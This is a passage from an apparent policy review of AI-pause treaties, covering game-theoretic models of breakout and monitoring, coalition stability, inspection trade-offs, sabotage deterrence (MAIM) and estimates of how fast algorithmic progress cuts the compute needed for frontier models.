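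| Follower is six months behind with equal compute | 6.89 months | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |

The calculation stops applying at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because so little time remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret project could catch up. Cooperation has not failed at that point, since catch-up time is still above the 3.45 months that cheaper monitoring requires.

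Matched safety research helps by making a mutual pause less dangerous, which gives each country more to lose by ending it. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which adds more than six months. The follower can still catch up just as quickly but has less incentive to try.

The window keeps shrinking towards zero for as long as compute grows, and this result matters more for a halt meant to last decades. Once the window is short, it roughly halves each time research capacity doubles, which happens every year in this model. Deterrence then requires twice as much monitoring every year, and countries would keep paying for it only if the cost per unit of monitoring also halved every year or cooperation became more valuable.

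A treaty could instead stop the growth of compute, for example by limiting chip production, which Scher and colleagues allow for. In Gan's equations, a follower whose research capacity stays constant needs the same time to catch up no matter when it starts. The model does not include secret improvements in algorithms, which would still shorten that time.

### Rivals of similar strength

In the main example, the follower has much less research capacity than the leader. If a follower six months behind instead has equal compute and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. The leader needed six months to make the same progress because it had less compute at the time. Deterring this follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, so from the first day monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but it would last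 only about five months by Gan's formula for this kind of follower.

When two countries have equal capability, a secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a violation. Gan therefore asks how large a decisive lead would have to be. If it equals the progress an unrestricted programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, cooperation never begins. Roussel and colleagues also find that near-equality favours racing.

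A wide lead therefore gives the leader more time to respond, but it can give the follower less reason to cooperate. If the leader expects 55% of strategic control instead of half, both under the agreement and in a race, the last possible date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the follower expects 55%, the date moves to month 25.7. A leader that wanted a longer agreement might have to offer the follower better terms than the follower would otherwise get, given its strength.

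### When the threat to restart is empty

Monitoring deters a violator only if the other side would respond to a violation. In Gan's game, the only response is to restart development, which has a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for continuing to wait. Restarting wins back a share of strategic control but costs more and adds a second dangerous programme to the first. The threat to restart is credible because, with the payoffs above, the regained control is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8.

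This balance depends on the race being only moderately dangerous. With the other numbers unchanged, restarting stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe with both countries racing passes about 53%. In the scenario Gan uses for the physical side of the model, that chance is 80% for a race from the start of the pause. At 80%, the expected value of the regained control is only 0.4, less than the 0.6 that restarting adds in development costs alone. The leader would keep waiting even after it discovered a breakout. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking out.

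Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to race becomes credible. At the main example's monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. Something else would have to sustain the agreement for the first six months.

When Gan lowers the chance that unrestricted development causes a catastrophe from 75% to 25%, the threat to restart development is credible from the beginning, but the rivals gain much less from cooperating. The agreement then lasts only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months at half the monitoring cost. In this model, the danger has to be great enough to justify paying for monitoring, but not so great that neither rival would dare to restart.

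Tan would not expect the threat to fail in this way, because in that model a state faces the same danger whether it races or waits. Whether the threat fails therefore depends largely on how much a second racer adds to the risk that the first has already created.

A regime could also threaten to sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. If an attack left the violator with 0 instead of 1.0, the deterrence condition would become 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, and a window of 4.4 months would be enough. On Gan's figures for catch-up time, cooperation would then be possible until about month 30. But attacking another major power could start a war, so this threat also works only if the violator believes the other side would carry it out.

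### What rivals know about each other

Inspections and declarations reveal each side's strength to the other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show how that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Each team in their model has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the most skill and speed combined wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

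In one model, two teams each regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 2, and dropping all precautions adds 1 to its score. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and 42% if each knows both.

Teams that know they are almost level in capability cut corners to get ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. But Armstrong and colleagues find that open information can be safer than private information when the teams are less hostile and skill matters little.

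*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the stronger side does not always win. Shared knowledge of each side's capability is then more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, shared knowledge is safer on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

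Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed openly that the rivals were close, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but do not test the model, because they were chosen as illustrations.

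Neither model includes an agreement, but applying them to one suggests that the openness needed for verification could make a race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Two governments that had counted each other's chips and found they were evenly matched might then race more recklessly than two that didn't know how they compared.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, which have a large effect on the result. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas give payoffs of 3.4 for a mutual pause, 4.8 for a breakout and 1.6 for a race. The shortest workable window rises to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends at about month 12. If control is worth only 2, a breakout and a mutual pause both have a payoff of 1.6, and neither country needs deterring. By contrast, doubling the time that unrestricted development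 takes, from 18 months to 36, moves the last date for cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption, and it covers resources but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan assumes too that every finding is true and public, and that more spending always speeds up detection. Real inspectors may face limits that more money cannot remove. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if a violator takes steps to hide them.

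The game also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, which does not follow from the rest of the model. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader but then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. A breakout would still end sustained non-development, but it would be worth the risk only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example for military pressure.

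Each calculation covers a single round of decisions, with no renewal or renegotiation. Repeated dealings could help, since a country that cheats today would lose the benefits of future cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition under which the threat to stop cooperating can sustain an agreement, but leaves open what happens when a country is wrongly thought to have cheated. Computer proof checkers have confirmed the paper's theorems, but whether real governments have the payoffs the theorems require is an empirical question.

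The month figures therefore follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The directions of the effects are better supported because they depend less on the exact values. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response lengthen an agreement, while growing compute shortens it. Even where Gan finds that cooperation is possible, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the model cannot give the probability that two governments would cooperate.

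## Models of a coalition of many states

Even if the United States and China both kept to a pause, a third state could eventually build the forbidden system, so a lasting agreement has to keep many more states in it. Economists have studied such groups mainly through environmental treaties, where every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it helps to pay for it. No outside authority can make sovereign states obey a treaty, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) looks for agreements that governments would keep out of self-interest.

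Such a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* also requires the coalition to be profitable, meaning that members do better than they would with no agreement.

### Why only four states join

Suppose that a state loses 1 by holding back on AI, but that its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3, perhaps because one fewer racer makes a disaster less likely. A state that held back alone would lose 0.7 overall, so no state does so without an agreement. Members of a coalition decide together whether to hold back. If all *k* members do, each gets 0.3*k* − 1. This is −0.1 with three members and 0.2 with four, so a coalition holds back only if it has at least four members.

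| Members | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 (the other three give up) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 59.0 | 59.7 |

If one member leaves a coalition of four, the coalition collapses. In any larger coalition, the others continue to hold back, so a member that leaves saves 1 and loses only 0.3. A state outside a coalition of four already gets 1.2 without holding back and would get 0.5 by joining. Membership therefore stops at four, whether the world has ten states or 200. With 200 states, the total gain is 236, about 2% of the 11,800 that full participation would bring.

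The stable number of members is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, uses such a linear game to prove that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the problem, three may be too many or 200 few enough. In this game, large coalitions are stable only when they achieve little. If the benefit in the example were 0.006, the coalition would have 167 members, but even if all 200 countries joined, each would gain only 0.2. In the two models in Barrett (1994), agreements also achieve little when many countries share a resource, and according to VoxEU, this remains true if the countries form two agreements instead of one.

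Repeated dealings can hold a larger coalition together if its members are patient and each expects that leaving would end the agreement for everyone. But ending the agreement would also hurt the remaining members, so a state thinking of leaving may not believe they would do it.

### When one state can undo the result

Nobody has to carry out the threat as long as every state keeps its AI below the threshold, but if one state exceeds it, the others lose what they were holding back for. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) calls global public goods that depend on the states that contribute least "weakest links", and treats them separately from goods that depend on everyone's combined effort. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, since one country where the disease still spreads can reinfect the rest. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect most real policy goals for AI chips to need some assurance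 that every relevant actor is complying.

Different payoffs show how this changes the incentives. If every state holds back, each gets 2. A state that crosses the threshold alone gets 1.5, because it gains an advantage but is also exposed to the danger. If several cross, each gets 0.5. Any state that holds back while another crosses gets −1.

A state that expects all the others to hold back will now do so too, since restraint yields 2 and crossing yields 1.5. It cannot enjoy the benefits of the agreement while breaking it. But if it expects even one other state to cross, it will cross as well, since crossing then yields 0.5 and restraint yields −1. Universal restraint and a general race are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which each state's arming frightens the others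 into arming, partly as a stag hunt.

Each state's choice then depends on how confident it is that the others will hold back. If *P* is the chance that all of them do, restraint is worth 2*P* − (1 − *P*) and crossing is worth 1.5*P* + 0.5(1 − *P*), so restraint is the better choice only if *P* is above 75%. If a government is 99% sure of each other state that is able to cross, and these chances are independent, restraint remains its better choice with up to 28 such states. At 95%, the limit is five. Adding capable states can therefore cause a race even if every one of them would prefer that nobody raced.

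Neither example fits AI perfectly. A government that values delay benefits even from partial restraint, so it again has an incentive to free-ride. Dasdan also describes models in which a fixed total harm from defecting is divided among the actors, so each bears a smaller share and is more tempted to defect as the group grows. That could apply to economic disruption, but every state would suffer the full harm of human extinction, however many states there were.

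### Paying or penalising a holdout

Suppose one state expects to win a race and values crossing the threshold at 4. It gains 2 by breaking the agreement, however much it trusts the others. The other states could keep it in the agreement with a payment of at least 2, a penalty of at least 2 that is certain to be imposed, or a mix of the two. In a group of 100 states, the payment looks small. Each of the other 99 gets 2 under the agreement and 0.5 in a race, so each would pay up to 1.5 to save the agreement, and an equal share of the payment is about 0.02.

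Secrecy raises the price. If the state loses its payment and suffers the penalty only when somebody finds the project, and the finding comes too late to undo the gain, then

chance of discovery × (payment + penalty) ≥ 2.

At a 50% chance of discovery, payment and penalty together must be worth 4. At 10% they must be worth 20.

Payments also encourage other states to claim to be holdouts, and any capable state can do so because any of them can wreck the agreement. If 43 of the 100 states demanded 2 each, the payments would total 86, but the other 57 could raise only 85.5. Some governments might also want things that money doesn't replace, such as military superiority or protection from a rival's superiority.

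Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions where offers are not enough. The two leaders themselves are harder to influence, because nobody else is in a good position to reward or punish them.

Trade penalties give a state enough reason to join a coalition only once enough others have joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a global public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the four-state example, joining an established coalition lowers a state's payoff by 0.7 on balance. If the same loss applies in a world of 200 states, members refuse to trade with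 outsiders, and each broken trading relationship lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.01, a state gains by joining only after 135 others have joined.

For AI chips, the tipping point could come with far fewer members. A handful of states could impose most of the penalty if they included the home countries of ASML, TSMC and the main memory makers. The penalty would have much less effect on a state that could make its own chips.

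### States with little to give up yet

Most governments could not build a frontier model today. They give up almost nothing by promising not to build one, and they might gain access to monitored chips or protection from sanctions. Many early signatures would therefore be a poor guide to how many governments would stay once keeping the promise meant giving something up.

A weakest-link goal fails if any one state crosses the threshold, so the important number is how many states are able to cross it. That number grows as the compute needed for a given capability falls. At the threefold yearly decline that Scher and colleagues cite, a state with a thousandth of the necessary chips would have enough in a little over six years without buying any more. Staying in the coalition would then mean giving up a capability within its reach, and its decision would also depend on its confidence in the other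 members and on what they offered it to stay.

Governments may have a reason to sign before that happens. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more when they hold office. A treaty helps them bind later governments, so more countries sign than in the usual models, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The effect is stronger when one country's conduct has little impact on others. With frontier AI, one country's conduct can have a large impact on others, so this motive may not add many members.

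### Inspections that reveal too much

In the models so far, states know what they are agreeing to and can check compliance by spending resources. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a case in which the checking itself is dangerous. One state can arm and another can monitor it. The monitoring state makes an offer, and the arming state decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to invest secretly in weapons. If the monitoring state sees cheating, it can withdraw its offer, build up its own arms or attack.

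Leaving out the discount for delay, the deal deters cheating if

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × prize − cost of trying.

The value of the deal here is the total the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward. A successful attempt is visible without monitoring, so monitoring only has to catch attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the deal is worth 5, the prize is worth 20, and an attempt costs 0.5 and has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 22% of these attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the requirement rises to 63%.

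There is also a maximum level of transparency that the inspected state will accept. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles, how weak an army is or whom to recruit for a coup. Past some point, the monitoring state would rather use this information than keep the deal, and the inspected state foresees this and refuses to open up. If the maximum is below the level of transparency the deal requires, no level of inspection works and there is no deal, although both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results when both states can arm.

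In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing useful to the other side, even if one state could arm quickly and its opponent was slow. Perfect monitoring would leave the opponent no worse off than without the deal, and both would save the cost of arming. This is more hopeful than Gan's two-party result, in which a short response window makes deterrence too expensive. But Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost almost nothing. In a real agreement, states would have to be able to afford the monitoring and to allow it without endangering their security.

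Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in great-power negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. These cases, including Iraq, account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the trade-off important but does not show that the trade-off was decisive in each failed negotiation.

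How bad the trade-off is depends on what inspectors must look at and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which requires visits to a few large plants, with a ban on making it into weapons, which could require visits to many military bases. Counting chips in big data centres is more like verifying the first ban, while checking what those chips compute or what researchers work on is more like verifying the second, particularly where a military shares the building. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones.

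If a forbidden model needs less compute each year, a secret attempt becomes more likely to succeed quickly, so the transparency requirement rises. The security ceiling may not rise with it, and the agreement could then become impossible to verify safely even if nobody has cheated.

Better tools for verifying how AI chips are used might let a coalition achieve more. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting each chip with a second processor that can prove how the chip has been used. States would have to trust this device, so two rival blocs might each supply a version, and the chip would lock if the two versions gave different results.

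### Sabotage in place of a treaty

A treaty of this kind needs every capable state to hold back, but a single state could impose a limit by sabotage if it were willing and able to stop the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the major powers already live under such a threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or keeps it. They expect the rivals to disable the project before it finishes, and that prospect to discourage anyone from starting.

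Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures. The series begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Then come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hiding a data centre from these measures would be hard. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

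Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification and a threat of force each side would continue in secret. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues answers part of this objection by including both verification and a threat of force. MAIM has a narrower aim than sustained non-development. It targets "destabilizing" projects and leaves room for other AI progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

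Deterrence is difficult when success would be so valuable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason to stop. If success would be worth ten times the cost of the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. Adding a punishment that does damage worth five times the project's cost would lower that figure to 60%, but would mean attacking things other than the project.

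MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that sabotage can be so reliable. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the limited sample of war games that the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. A lasting regime would also have to stop one project after another, and sabotage that stopped 90% of projects would have only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row.

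Saboteurs also have to know when to act. Chips and data centres are visible from outside, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms matter too, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A government might mistake chips bought for a national cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or miss the real project. If each side fears that such a mistake will lead the other to strike, each has a reason to strike first. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

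The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that AI will take over research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and that there may be little time left once the last step is visible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, since no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response. That comparison is not close, because an attack that blacks out a country is obvious when it happens, whereas a research programme's shift from mostly to fully automated may not be.

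The threat might also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

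Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals would spy, panic and consider preventive attacks anyway, and an agreed ladder with inspections would make this less chaotic. They add that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because it slows a determined racer and forces it to spend money on defences. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to reduce the risk of war, but they concede that it may only delay a breakout, and sustained non-development requires preventing one.

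Some critics would strengthen defences instead. Mazarr wants the two powers to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. Such measures might make a race less likely to turn into a war, but hidden and hardened data centres would be harder for a restriction regime to inspect or shut down.

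MIRI would move the red line earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Both are easier to detect than a model's abilities, and acting on them leaves more time before anyone gains a decisive advantage. But this line would forbid ordinary commercial activity, and states would have to give up some of the benefits of AI long before any project had become dangerous.

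## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

In drafting their treaty, Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the true rate is higher, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner than the drafters planned for. If it is lower, a regime could allow larger clusters and might need fewer restrictions on research.

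The draft bans training runs starting at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires developers to report runs starting at 10²². Once the compute needed for a forbidden model has fallen a hundredfold, its developer no longer has to report the run. A hundredfold fall takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, halvings. That would take 4.4 years if the requirement halves every eight months, and about 13 years if it halves every 24 months. After that fall, 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would finish the run in 18 days, and a single H100 would finish it in less than ten months.

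### A trend fitted to hundreds of models

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, because developers rarely train an old design again on a modern budget. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from about 230 models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. For each model they recorded the number of weights *N*, the amount of training text *D*, the date *Y* and how badly the model predicted the next word in standard test texts. They then fitted an equation of the form

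error = (*A*/*N*^α) × e^(−*aY*) + (*B*/*D*^β) × e^(−*bY*).

The first term is the error that comes from having too few weights, and the second is the error from too little text. The exponential factors let a newer model do better with the same *N* and *D*. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the time in which the compute needed for a fixed error halves is

ln 2 ÷ (*a*/α + *b*/β).

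In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold fall each year, which is the source of the usual figure of threefold.

New methods and bigger budgets arrived together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The fitted trend also implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2014 and 2023, but no saving of that size appears in the data. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern method.

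### Estimates from recent models

Predicting the next word is a long way from the abilities that worry governments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score *C*. They related it to training compute *F* by

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one set of methods at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on *k*. One family alone gives a factor of four and another gives 20, and the intervals run from one, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

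MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a score falls once a model has reached it. For each score, the essay draws a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median line and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

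In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic said that such a wide spread in the estimates showed that the method was unreliable, and blamed two unusually inefficient models. The essay's author reran the analysis without those models and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic then withdrew that part of the objection, but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The critic agreed that threefold was too low and, when asked for a forecast, expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

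Catch-up rates indicate how soon a small group could rebuild today's best models. They are less reliable for estimating how soon a violator could go beyond those models, because the violator would have nobody to copy.

Ho guesses in Epoch AI's newsletter that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The published estimates Ho reviewed have error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's guess includes post-training, for which there is little public data. By this estimate, the drafters' figure of threefold a year is plausible but optimistic.

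### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers can also measure progress with ablation experiments, in which they remove one innovation from a modern model, train it again and see how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small language models and found that most innovations each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so a modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network in use before 2017, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual savings.

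This is far short of 22,000. They propose that the gap arises because the biggest innovations save more compute as training runs grow. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating that trend to the scale of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale contribute only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

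The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating a line across several orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the slope would produce a large error in that figure. The finding that efficiency gains differ with scale is better supported than any of the totals, because it appears within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

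This matters for a regime because a violator with a small cluster gets the smaller gains. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the experiments, efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose budgets kept growing, but only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer, a gain that can't be repeated. The factor of 2.6, spread over the six years from 2017 to 2023, gives a halving time of more than four years. Better data might have added up to another factor of three, which would shorten the halving time to about two years.

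Data may have contributed more than that. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han retrained the leading public model design of each year from 2019 to 2025 on the leading public dataset of each year, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut the requirement 1.57-fold a year, halving it every 18 months. Most of these datasets are selections from the same scrape of the web, so this source of progress may run out. Until it does, a research ban that covered model designs but not data would miss most of the gain.

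| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest model to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.1 years |
| MIRI, median | As above | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 tests | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
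| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Separate innovations, with growing budgets | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Old and new designs and data at a small, fixed scale | 1.57-fold | 10 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The fastest ones include post-training and copying from stronger models, while the slowest one excludes both and keeps the budget small. Over the 20-year period in some drafts, whether a compute threshold is usable depends on which estimate applies. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 24 months, the regime would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²¹ to hold capability steady. With an eight-month halving, the limit would have to fall to about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 completes in under three seconds. Efficiency gains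 would presumably reach a ceiling long before that point, but nobody knows where it is.

### Would progress continue during a halt?

All these figures come from a period when companies were racing to improve AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and companies hired thousands of people to find improvements. The figures show that large savings were possible under those conditions. None come from a period when compute did not grow and the research was illegal, so the effect of a halt has to be inferred from what research requires.

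*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple model in which AI progress depends on compute. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In the model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. Taken to its limit, the model implies that freezing compute would stop progress. But it assumes that better software cannot sustain progress by itself, and a regime would need to know whether that is true.

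*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a reason to expect progress to continue. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on better chips and had similar or lower scores. But DeepSeek's engineers could draw on years of published work from companies with growing budgets, and members of a regime would gradually lose that supply of research.

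*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with only the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

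Some innovations matter far more than others, so half of the innovations need not amount to half of the progress. The catalogue also covers only the experiments that inventors published, leaving out failed attempts and later full-scale tests. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would waste less computing and look for ideas that suit small models. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used to develop a new one has grown 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap would interfere with future research more than it would have with past research.

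Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This suggests that small groups are less of a concern, but what counts as a lot of compute has changed. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used 4×10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 can now do in 28 hours.

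Recognising a good idea may be harder than testing it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could look useless in a small experiment but prove valuable in a large one, so a group with few chips would pass it over. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives more reason to trust small tests of model designs, if researchers check their assumptions, but finds small tests a poor guide for work on data. If most of the recent savings in compute came from data, this is a serious handicap for a hidden project.

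A ban would also drive people out of the field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if governments enforced the ban convincingly. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would mean that the compute needed for a given capability halved every 80 months instead of every eight, and took 44 years to fall a hundredfold. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would probably reduce progress by less than nine-tenths.

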